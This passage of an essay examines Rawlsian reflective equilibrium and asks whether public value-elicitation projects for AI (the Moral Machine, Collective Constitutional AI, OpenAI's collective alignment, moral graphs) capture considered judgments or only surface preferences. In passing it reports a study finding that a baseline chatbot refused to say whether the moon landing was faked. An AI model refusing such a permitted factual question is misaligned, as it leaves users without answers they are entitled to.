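# Collective reflective equilibrium and the aggregation of surface preferences

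## What reflective equilibrium requires of a person and of a population

A person reaches reflective equilibrium when her moral judgments and principles fit one another, after she has adjusted each to the other and weighed the serious alternatives. Philosophers also use the phrase for the procedure that leads to this state. John Rawls named the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it has since become the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

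When Rawls described reflective equilibrium, he had in mind one person thinking, or at most a writer and a reader. Several procedures are now meant to find out what a whole population values, including mass surveys, voting on short statements, brief interviews by chatbot, deliberative polls (which question a random sample before and after briefing and moderated discussion) and group discussion with an AI system as mediator. Reflective equilibrium requires a good deal, and those requirements determine whether any of these procedures produces something like it for a group or only a tally of first reactions.

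### The method, step by step

A person's moral opinions owe something to her upbringing, her temperament and the last thing she read. The method is a way of working on them without pretending to start from nowhere. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), lays it out as a recipe:

1. Start with the moral judgments you now hold.
2. Screen them, and keep those you made under decent conditions.
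3. Propose principles that would account for the ones you kept.
4. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
5. Repeat the fourth step until nothing conflicts.

Judgments that survive the second step are called considered judgments. The handout's screen removes judgments that change from one day to the next, and those a person made hesitantly, without knowing the relevant facts, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain or lose by the answer. A considered judgment can be as particular as "he was wrong to do that, because it hurt her" or as general as "people ought to keep their promises".

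The fourth step does not specify whether to revise the principle or the judgment. Rawls was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and he treated such convictions as "provisional fixed points" that any theory of justice had to fit, though even these could be revised. He was much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and there he looked to principles for guidance. He called the end state an equilibrium because principles and judgments coincide, and reflective because the person knows which principles her judgments conform to and where those principles come from. Someone whose answers are consistent but who could not name a principle behind them has not reached reflective equilibrium. A new case can disrupt the equilibrium, and the method does not guarantee that a person will reach one or that only one is possible.

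### From Rawls's judges to Daniels's triple

*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951), published twenty years before the book, described a procedure more like a panel. It began with a class of "competent moral judges", defined as people of normal intelligence who know the facts, look for reasons on both sides, try to know their own prejudices and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls kept only those decisions that passed seven tests, several of which opinion polls would have difficulty meeting. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical questions. Everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judgment must also be stable across judges. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest cannot tell, none of their judgments counts as considered. By this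 test, nobody would have a considered judgment about abortion if competent judges were as divided over it as the public is.

In the 1951 paper, Rawls also tests a principle by whether the judges accept it after criticism and open discussion, and after each has thought it over alone. The principle gains further support if it conflicts with some of their judgments and they come to feel that those judgments were mistaken. Rawls gives the example of people who condemn others for traits that those others could not have changed even if they had chosen to. This is common, and many people withdraw the blame once someone points it out.

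By 1971, Rawls no longer required judges to agree for a judgment to count as considered. The person making it needed only the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Rawls cited Nelson Goodman, who in 1955 had described the same mutual adjustment for rules of inference. Mikhail's *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (2011) identifies two slightly different accounts of reflective equilibrium in Rawls's 1971 book. In the earlier pages, it helps to justify the "original position", an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their own place in society. Some thirty pages later, it is the state of a person who has weighed various rival conceptions of justice and has either revised her judgments to accord with one of them or kept her original judgments. The later account requires a person to consider rival views, but not to change her judgments.

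Rawls explicitly distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium in his 1975 paper *The Independence of Moral Theory*. In narrow equilibrium, a person considers only principles that roughly match what she already thinks, and resolves small discrepancies. In wide equilibrium, she has also had the chance to consider other plausible moral conceptions and the grounds for them, ideally "all feasible conceptions and all reasonable arguments for them". Nobody reaches that ideal, and Rawls, who doubted that anyone could, compared his own theory with only a few familiar ones. An equilibrium can therefore be more or less wide, and it would be unfair to fail a public consultation for falling short of the ideal.

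Even narrow equilibrium can surprise people. Norman Daniels, who did the most after Rawls to develop the method, gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003). Many people think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some change their minds when they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule about age that applies over whole lifetimes need not treat one person worse than another. They do so without having considered any rival moral theory.

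Daniels gave the distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium its usual form in a 1979 paper, reprinted in his *Justice and Justification* (1996). He wanted to defend the method against the charge that it was only a disguised appeal to intuition. Holmgren (1989), in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes his definition of narrow equilibrium as an ordered pair of (a) one person's considered moral judgments at one time and (b) a set of principles that systematises them economically. Wide equilibrium adds (c) the relevant background theories, for instance about what a person is or what morality does in a society, and all three must cohere. Daniels also imposed an "independence constraint", which requires the judgments that support the principles (a\*) and those that support the background theories (a\*\*) to be disjoint to some significant degree. Otherwise the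 theories would give the principles no support beyond what they already had.

Mikhail and the Harvard handout both express doubt that Rawls meant reflective equilibrium to include background theories alongside considered judgments and principles. His 1975 paper, "The Independence of Moral Theory", argued, after all, that moral theory can largely do without the theory of meaning or of personal identity. The three-part account has become the standard reading anyway, and the dispute matters little for judging public procedures, since on either reading a person has to consider views that are not her own.

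### A chatbot and a question about abortion

Suppose Ana thinks a chatbot should never give a view on abortion, and also that it should answer sincere questions honestly. She has never had reason to consider these two beliefs together.

She first screens her two judgments. She formed her opinion about abortion on an evening when a news story had made her furious, so she waits a few days and asks herself again, and she still holds it. She does not work for an AI company or a campaign, and she knows roughly what chatbots do, so she keeps both judgments.

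She next tries to explain her first judgment with the principle that a chatbot should keep silent wherever citizens deeply disagree. But citizens also disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, and she is sure a chatbot should answer that question. So she narrows the principle to disagreements about values. A chatbot may now tell a user how late in pregnancy the law permits an abortion, as her judgment about honesty already required. Her principle and judgments now fit together tolerably well, in a narrow equilibrium that she reached without listening to anyone who thinks differently.

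Then a friend objects with the case of a frightened nineteen-year-old who has nobody else to ask and types in a sincere question about whether it would be wrong to end her pregnancy. A flat refusal leaves her alone with the question, and it is hardly neutral, because it treats the question as one that decent people do not discuss. An older friend would at least go through the considerations with her.

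Ana cannot dismiss this, but she has a reply. One system has the same conversation with millions of people, and a verdict repeated so often could shift a country's opinion as no older friend ever could. This is a background theory in Daniels's sense, a claim about how opinion forms in a society, and she can use the independence constraint to test it. If she believes it only because she dislikes the thought of chatbots discussing abortion, it repeats her first judgment and adds no support. She applies it to a television channel that most of the country watches and finds she would want the same restraint there.

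So she now thinks that when someone asks, a chatbot should set out the strongest considerations on each side, withhold a verdict, and tell the user that it is withholding one and why. She has also come to think that honesty forbids deception and evasion but does not require an answer to everything. Someone else might have heard the same objection, concluded that the girl was owed a verdict, and also been in equilibrium.

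If Ana had taken a survey on the first evening, it would have recorded "never", and "agree" for an item about honesty. Both are surface preferences, meaning answers recorded as first given, without being tested against reasons, rival views or the person's other commitments. The term describes how an answer came about, not its content. Another respondent might have ticked "never" after thinking about the matter for ten years, and the two answers would look the same in the data. A surface preference may even be exactly what the person would hold at the end, but neither she nor the pollster knows this until she has tested it.

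Aggregation, which combines many answers into one by a fixed rule such as majority vote, does not supply the missing test. In 1951 Rawls expected that individual predilections would tend to cancel out over many persons and cases, but he was speaking of judgments that had already passed his seven tests.

### Three things "collective" can mean

Apart from the friend's objection, Ana's case involves only her own thinking. Reflective equilibrium can be extended from one person to a population in at least three ways, and people who speak of a collective equilibrium do not always specify which they mean.

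Each member of a population might reach her own equilibrium, and the results might coincide. Rawls calls an equilibrium general when "the same conception is affirmed in everyone's considered judgments", and full when it is also wide. According to Daniels's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Rawls seemed to think in *A Theory of Justice* that everybody could converge on one shared wide equilibrium. He had given up that view by *Political Liberalism* (1993). Moral questions are complex and people's experience differs, so free people who reason well end up with different religions and philosophies. They can still share one part of their views, a public conception of justice, which a Kantian, a follower of Mill and a religious believer each endorse for their own reasons. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus, and it requires much less agreement from a population than a shared wide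 equilibrium does. For example, a Catholic and a secular liberal can agree on what a chatbot should do when somebody asks about abortion without agreeing about abortion itself.

The members might instead look for an equilibrium together. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that Rawls meant this all along, citing his habit of writing "we" and his account of justification as argument addressed to people who disagree. The pronoun is thin evidence, since academics often write "we" for "I", as Cunningham acknowledges. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, also quotes a line against this reading, in which Rawls says that only the views of the reader and the author count. Cunningham's better argument, which does not depend on what Rawls intended, is that there are far too many relevant considerations for one person to work through alone. Knight accepts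 much of this, since a person can hardly find out how her social position has shaped her opinions without looking at the opinions of others. But he insists that the final decision be hers, because a community's shared views may rest on error, self-interest or brute strength. On his view, discussion helps each member towards her own equilibrium, and whether the group as such can have one is a further question.

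Others might instead construct the equilibrium on the population's behalf, as when ethicists collect the public's judgments and do the adjusting themselves. The people who supply the judgments then do none of the revising.

Each sense requires different evidence. Establishing a general equilibrium requires knowing how every member, or at least a fair sample of them, reasoned. A claim about a joint search must be judged by the quality of the discussion, and a claim about a constructed equilibrium by the reasoning of whoever constructed it.

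### Six conditions

Neither Rawls nor Daniels wrote a checklist for public consultations. Their texts contain most of one, in pieces.

1. Screened judgments. Participants know the relevant facts, are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Otherwise the process begins with mistakes and moods and may simply organise them.
2. Time. Rawls gives no number of hours, but his judges accept a principle only after each has thought it over, and going back and forth takes several rounds. An opinion that has lasted five minutes may not last ten.
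3. Exposure to counterarguments. This is what makes an equilibrium wide. A person who hears only congenial arguments can tidy her views but has no occasion to doubt them.
4. Revision after exposure. Participants can change their answers once they have heard the other side, and the procedure records the later answer. Holding fast counts. Without a second answer, nobody can tell a view that survived a challenge from one that never met any.
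5. Coherence. Consistency is too weak: Daniels requires that some of a person's beliefs support or explain others. Judgments that merely sit next to each other give no guidance in a case where two of them apply, and the hard cases are mostly of that kind.
6. Sharing across persons. Members of the population affirm the same conception, possibly for different reasons. Where they do not, there may be many equilibria in the population but no general one.

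The first five conditions concern what each participant does, and only the sixth concerns the population. All of them come in degrees.

The screening condition is the most contested. The list above omits confidence, which is part of the handout's screen, for a reason Knight illustrates with an example. Two principles, P and Q, each imply ten judgments about the same ten cases. A person hesitantly holds all ten of P's judgments. She holds one of Q's with complete confidence and has no confidence in the other nine. If she discards every hesitant judgment at the outset, Q fits better because it matches the one judgment left, while P matches none. Knight calls it bizarre to treat the ten as though they did not count, and it is hard to disagree. A survey that drops everyone who answered "not sure" discards hesitant judgments in the same way, but across many people.

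The Harvard handout raises a similar doubt about requiring calm, since people may sometimes recognise a grave wrong better when they are morally outraged than when they are composed. It suggests admitting judgments made in outrage and treating the rule against them as a background belief that can be revised like any other. That seems right in principle, but someone organising a consultation cannot tell in advance which participants are angry for good reason, so calm remains the safer default.

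### The objection from coherent prejudice

A population could meet all six conditions to a fair degree and still be wrong. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that Rawls had given no reason to think that the strength of a person's initial moral beliefs has anything to do with their credibility. Making the beliefs cohere does not help, because false beliefs can be coherent too. A bigot can be calm, well informed and personally disinterested, and his principles can match his judgments perfectly. Daniels concedes that Rawls's requirements of calm and adequate information do not by themselves answer this objection.

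The objection succeeds against narrow equilibrium, because nothing in that procedure would make the bigot question his views. Wide equilibrium requires him to consider moral views that condemn his own, and what psychology and history suggest about where his judgment came from. Knight would also have him seek out experiences that offset his upbringing, and gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women. Daniels adds that Brandt's approach is no better off. Brandt wanted to base ethics on desires that have withstood criticism by facts and logic, but the society that shaped people's prejudices also shaped their desires.

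None of this guarantees a good result. As the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges, someone who starts with an unshakable commitment to killing at random may still hold it at the end. The reply establishes that wide equilibrium can expose a prejudice through the third and fourth conditions. It therefore doesn't apply to a procedure that omits counterarguments or never asks people again after they have heard them.

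A prejudice that everybody shares is even harder to correct, because no participant will argue against it and the unanimity will look like success on the sixth condition. Knight recommends that people working out principles for their own society learn how moral views vary between societies, because the comparison may show them how their own institutions have shaped what they think. A sample from a single country, however representative, does not provide that comparison unless somebody introduces it.

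## The case for aggregating judgments as people give them

Anyone who wants to correct a population's prejudices must first decide which of its opinions are prejudices. Defenders of aggregation would rather nobody made that decision. They would ask the people who have to live with a rule what they think of it, and count the answers as given.

The case for aggregating judgments as people give them begins with equality. In social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, a voting rule is anonymous if any two voters could swap ballots without changing the result. A professor's ballot then counts as much as a bus driver's, and someone who has thought about the question for ten years gets no extra weight. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers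 should draw on this theory when people disagree about how a system should behave. They expect the resulting system to be fairer, because more people have a say, and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers to factual questions, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

People's answers are often muddled, but a designer who corrects them has to assume that each person has "true" values behind her answers. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such values correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse the power to correct answers by removing inconvenient ones. The second worry seems well founded, because an organiser who dislikes the result of a consultation has a motive to conclude that the participants were confused.

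A fixed rule is also open to inspection. AI companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, the developer fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, and the chatbot learns to score well on it. Where people disagree, the fitting resolves the disagreement in a way nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues propose that several people rank the same answers and that the developer combine their rankings by an explicit function. Critics can then criticize the function or apply a different one to the same rankings.

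Finally, voting is cheap. Discussion takes rooms, moderators and free evenings, while a website can collect votes from millions.

### Forty million decisions about driverless cars

The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, collected moral judgments from the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor sees thirteen scenarios in which a driverless car's brakes have failed, and clicks on the outcome she prefers in each. In one scenario, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

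The accidents differ in nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, averaged over everything else. The preferences for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers were weak. Nearly half a million visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. It covered six traits, including income, religion and politics, and none of them reversed any preference. Countries differed more, and the researchers sorted 130 of them into three clusters.

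The participants came across what its makers call a "serious game" and chose to play it, so their responses, though numerous, do not represent the population of any country. The standard error on the age preference is only 0.0008, but adding more visitors of the same kind cannot correct for the absence of people who never visited.

### A car that holds an election

The website's original purpose, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recalls, was purely descriptive. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went further and used its data to make decisions. Ethicists have argued about principles for centuries without settling on any, they reasoned, and a machine could do without such principles if it aggregated people's opinions. They took 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each, and built a system in four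 steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to each voter, which predicts her choice between outcomes she has never seen.
3. Merge the individual models into one model of the whole electorate.
4. When a car faces a dilemma that no technical or legal constraint resolves, use the merged model to infer how everyone would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

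In the merged model, every outcome x has a typical utility μ(x), which depends on features such as the number and age of the victims. Individual utilities scatter around it in a normal distribution with variance ½. The share of voters who prefer outcome a to outcome b is therefore

P(a over b) = Φ(μ(a) − μ(b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a's typical utility is 0.5 higher than b's, 69% of voters prefer a. Noothigattu and colleagues then prove a convenient theorem. The outcome with the highest μ wins, or ties for first place, under every voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules qualify, so there is no need to choose between them.

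The theorem depends heavily on the model. Here are 23 ballots that Conitzer and colleagues use to show how much the choice of rule can matter:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

B has the most first places, with 9. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins it with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The theorem covers the first two rules, yet they disagree here because no merged model of this kind could produce these ballots. Such a model puts every outcome on a single scale and treats disagreement as scatter around it, whereas these voters fall into blocs and their majority preferences form a cycle. The choice of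 rule stops mattering only once the model treats these blocs as noise. The visitors to the Moral Machine may have had no such blocs, and the survey of their traits gives some support for that, but it is still an assumption that a different electorate might not satisfy.

Noothigattu and colleagues also cite the hope that people's idiosyncratic moral mistakes will cancel out in the aggregate, much as Rawls expected predilections to. This may work for independent mistakes, but adding more voters won't remove a mistake that most of them share.

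### Statement voting on Polis

Participants on Polis, an online platform, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They can also add statements of their own for others to vote on, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine can only answer the site's questions. The Polis software uses principal components analysis to place people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into opinion groups using k-means clustering. The groups reflect how people voted, without regard to age or party.

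Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how to score a statement by its "group-aware consensus". They estimate the share of each group that agrees with the statement, and multiply the shares together:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if there is any group in which nobody does.

Suppose 800 participants fall into one group and 200 into another. A statement that 86% of each group supports has 860 supporters and scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. A second statement that 99% of the large group and 60% of the small one support has 912 supporters but scores only 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59. The formula ranks the first statement higher, despite its lower total, because it has strong support in both groups.

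This protects a minority but makes people's influence less equal. Two more supporters from the small group would raise the first statement's score as much as eight more from the large one. The rule is still anonymous in the technical sense, because the groups are derived from the ballots, so two people who swapped ballots would also swap groups. The score also depends on the number of groups. If the software had found three groups, each with 86% support, the score would have been 0.64, even though nobody had voted differently.

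### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. Its staff had compiled one from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public for another.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. They told participants that the process would produce rules to train a chatbot. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers report an average of 34 votes per person, although their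 totals give 38. They then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or beyond what a constitution could change, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements, so a typical participant voted on roughly one in seven.

The votes produced two opinion groups that agreed on a good deal, with the median statement scoring 0.70 for group-aware consensus. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts matched Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

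The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotyping. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language, and people who used both had little preference between them. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other refused to answer. On political survey questions, though, the public's model resembled Americans of every political leaning slightly less than the other model did, by two or three percentage points, probably because people had asked for impartiality and it more often declined to give an opinion.

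Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model follows any particular principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The vote also didn't settle what to do when two principles conflict. The researchers included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The formula does prevent a large group from outvoting a smaller one that votes as a bloc, but the description is accurate for a minority scattered across the groups. If 3% of participants in each group are blind and they alone reject a statement, the statement can still score 0.94. The principle about disability got in because sighted and able-bodied participants supported it.

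### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Model Spec, whereas earlier pilot studies of similar size had shown people proposed rules as well as model behaviour. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had drafted and wrote some of their own.

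A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, and its rankings matched participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document. Some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

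Where the rankings diverged, a researcher or another model drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, deferred others and set others aside. They weighed risks that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation. This is reasonable, but much of the case for aggregation no longer applies, because no published rule links the rankings to the final text and the company decides which of the public's views to act on. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

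The three exercises give a participant rather different things to do:

| | What she reads | What she answers | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Two outcomes of an accident | One click per accident, 13 in a session | Nothing in the scenarios, which the site generates |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Instructions, answers to common questions and short statements | Agree, disagree or pass, about 38 times | The agenda, by adding statements after 30 votes |
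| OpenAI's public input | Prompts, each with four possible answers | Rankings, scores and written reasons for 5 to 20 prompts | The criteria, by writing her own |

OpenAI did not take its proposed changes back to the participants for confirmation.

### Whether counting avoids the moral choices

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue against Conitzer and colleagues that counting preferences does not avoid deep moral commitments. Someone still has to decide who has standing, how to elicit and measure opinions, and which aggregation rule to use. Baum and Slavkovik say that aggregation shifts the moral choices into these decisions, where they are often hidden.

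Projects have given standing to different groups. In one, the electorate was whoever visited a website, and in another it was American adults who had already heard of generative AI. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reuses the Moral Machine data, with 137 countries as the voters. It represents each country by 24 numerical weights and calculates how that country would choose in 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas that nobody living there has seen. Every country has one vote, whatever its population. This is a good way to test a voting method, but treating countries equally is a different moral idea from treating people equally, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

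Measuring people's judgments involves similar choices. Because the Moral Machine varied social status, Awad and colleagues could report that visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people. A visitor who thinks status is irrelevant has no way to say so, and at best her choices will happen to favor neither group overall. The list of options can matter too. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

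Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish combining people's opinions from weighing the considerations within a case. In their example, a content moderation system must decide whether to remove the photograph "Napalm Girl". The photograph shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war, and the child, now a woman, is still alive. Knowing how many people care about each consideration does not settle how much weight it should get in this case. Huang and colleagues faced the same problem with their conflicting principles.

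Conitzer and colleagues can accept most of this. They spend much of their paper on who should give feedback, in what form, and what rule developers should use to combine it. They also question whether anonymity, which means counting all evaluators equally, is right for AI, since some evaluators may know more than others. Their best reply is that every procedure involves these choices, including a committee of ethicists, and an explicit rule at least lets outsiders find them and try alternatives. Huang and colleagues released their anonymised votes and code, so a critic of the 0.723 cut-off can change it and see which principles drop out.

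The reply works well for statement voting but less well for a reward model or for OpenAI's exercise, where part of the combining happens inside a trained model and part in internal meetings. Defenders who use this reply must also give up their claim that nobody decides whose views need correcting, because someone at Anthropic or the Collective Intelligence Project decided which statements were nonsense.

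### Whether preferences are the right thing to count

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the problem starts earlier, with the input. They criticize what they call the "preferentist" assumption that preferences represent human values well enough for an AI system to aim at satisfying them, in aggregate where many people are involved. They hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a record of choices omits the reasons. Two visitors to the Moral Machine may both sacrifice the passengers, one because the pedestrians are children and the other because passengers accept a risk when they get in. Their clicks are identical, so they can't be used to predict what either visitor would choose if the children were in the car.

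Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that an aggregate of preferences may not reflect what is good for people or morally acceptable. A preference can be consistent and still be vile. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people may also be misinformed, or may have come to want less because their circumstances are constrained. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with norms that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on.

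This objection is much stronger against the Moral Machine than against Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues asked for rules that a chatbot should follow, which are already norms for a role, and they used a formula to look for agreement. But the agreement is thin, because two people can both vote for a chatbot that is "unbiased" and disagree about every actual case of bias, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also didn't have to persuade each other or give anything up, as people do when they negotiate. OpenAI did at least ask participants for their reasons.

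A defender of aggregation can also ask how anyone would know that millions of stakeholders had agreed. The stakeholders would have to vote or choose representatives, which raises the questions about standing and rules again. Negotiation also has its own inequalities. Li warns that participatory methods put the burden of articulating values on the communities concerned and could deepen existing inequalities. A person with two jobs can more easily vote on 38 statements than attend a series of meetings.

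These are good arguments for keeping voting as a way to reach decisions, but votes still leave out people's reasons. Without those reasons, nobody can tell whether a vote reflects a considered judgment or a surface preference.

### How the procedures fare on the six conditions

Conitzer and colleagues do not claim to produce a reflective equilibrium, and only counting votes is not a flaw in a voting rule. The six conditions matter if someone presents the result as what the public would think on reflection.

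The three exercises screened participants only lightly. The Moral Machine was open to anyone. Huang and colleagues checked that participants had heard of generative AI, but later suggested that examples of model behaviour would have helped people connect abstract principles with what a chatbot does. None of the exercises tried to establish that participants were calm or disinterested.

The participants also had little need to take their time. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) mentions that the Moral Machine logged the duration of each response in seconds. OpenAI's participants wrote reasons, which takes longer than clicking and may prompt second thoughts.

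A Polis participant may read a statement she rejects. One of the starting statements asked the AI to protect free speech even for harmful content, and another asked it to put marginalised communities first. But a statement alone gives her no reason to change her mind, so it doesn't serve as a counterargument. None of the exercises presented the other side's case to participants and then asked them again, so they had no chance to revise their answers after hearing it. Whether they would have changed their answers, or even repeated them a week later, is a separate empirical question. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce "a more reflective public voice".

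Any coherence comes from the researchers. Noothigattu and colleagues fit a model to each voter that treats her inconsistencies as noise, so the model is coherent even if her clicks were not. On Polis, Ana could have voted for both of her conflicting judgments about chatbots and abortion, and both could have entered the constitution, leaving the language model trained on it to reconcile them. OpenAI came closest to Rawls's back-and-forth. It compared judgments about particular answers with written principles and, where they conflicted, sometimes changed the principles and sometimes set the judgments aside. But OpenAI made these adjustments itself, so any equilibrium would be one that the company constructed on the public's behalf.

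Sharing across people is the condition these procedures meet best. Group-aware consensus measures agreement among people who otherwise vote differently, and Huang and colleagues found a lot of it. But their participants agreed on separate statements, most of which each participant had never voted on, and this falls well short of a general equilibrium.

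## The case for chatbot interviews and a moral graph

A vote records what people think now, but people learn. A father who believes in strict discipline may notice after a few years that his son works hardest at whatever he is curious about. He will usually say that he had misunderstood what he wanted, not that his tastes had changed. If he is polled alongside a hundred fathers who have not had this experience, his answer makes up less than one per cent of the result.

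Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to averaging people's values or looking for those with the broadest support, because either would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Both would also discard context. Someone who lives alone in a city and someone with a family of twelve in a small town may hold different values because they lead different lives, and an average of the two may suit neither.

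Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, has a chatbot interview people about their values and then asks them which values are wiser than others. The answers form a "moral graph", a network in which an arrow from one value to another means that participants judged the second wiser in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the graph as a target for training language models. They belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit. OpenAI, where Lowe worked during most of the project, supported the research.

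Like aggregation, the proposal lets anyone take part, and nobody picks the experts in advance, but opinions end up with different weights. The model is Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared object and better contributions can replace worse ones.

### Values as what a person attends to

Klingefjord and colleagues borrow a definition of values from the philosopher Charles Taylor: "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They don't want a word such as "freedom" or a slogan such as "pro-life", which many people offer when asked for their values. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and look for somewhere that allows an intimate conversation. The wish for intimacy expresses a value because intimacy is part of what the person cares about in the friendship, whereas being open matters only as a means to having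 dinner.

In the moral graph proposal, a value is a set of things a person pays attention to when she makes a certain kind of choice, which makes it definite enough to judge a chatbot by. A values card lists these things under a title and a short summary. "Honesty" becomes at least three cards. One directs attention to doubts about one's own claims and the line between fact and speculation, another to how one's words could be misread, and a third to the bodily sense of meaning what one says. Two people who both vote for an honest chatbot on Polis may have different cards in mind.

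Klingefjord and colleagues expect the format to reduce conflict as well as vagueness. "Pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader" conflict, but a chatbot could act on values behind both in one reply. In the interviews, a value behind the first was to encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and a value behind the second was to help her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

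### What "wiser" means

As Klingefjord and colleagues use the word, a person considers value A "wiser" than value B in some context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. A may clarify what was really important about B, an idea they take from Taylor, who calls such a step an "epistemic gain". Or A may balance B adequately against other important values, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who speaks of a "more comprehensive value". Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of honesty and tact, which often conflict. Someone who comes to value respect for the person she is talking to may find that it explains when each should come first.

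This method requires only the local judgment that a particular move from one value to another was an improvement, not an ultimate principle of morality. Participants in the study thought that a parent who goes from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves that aim better. Some moves are not improvements. A parent who goes from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, for example, has turned to something else that also matters. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a "shift in focus", and the graph should have no arrow for it.

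Building a moral graph is much closer to reflective equilibrium than counting votes is, because the graph is supposed to map how people revise their values for the better.

### From a question to a graph

The procedure has seven steps:

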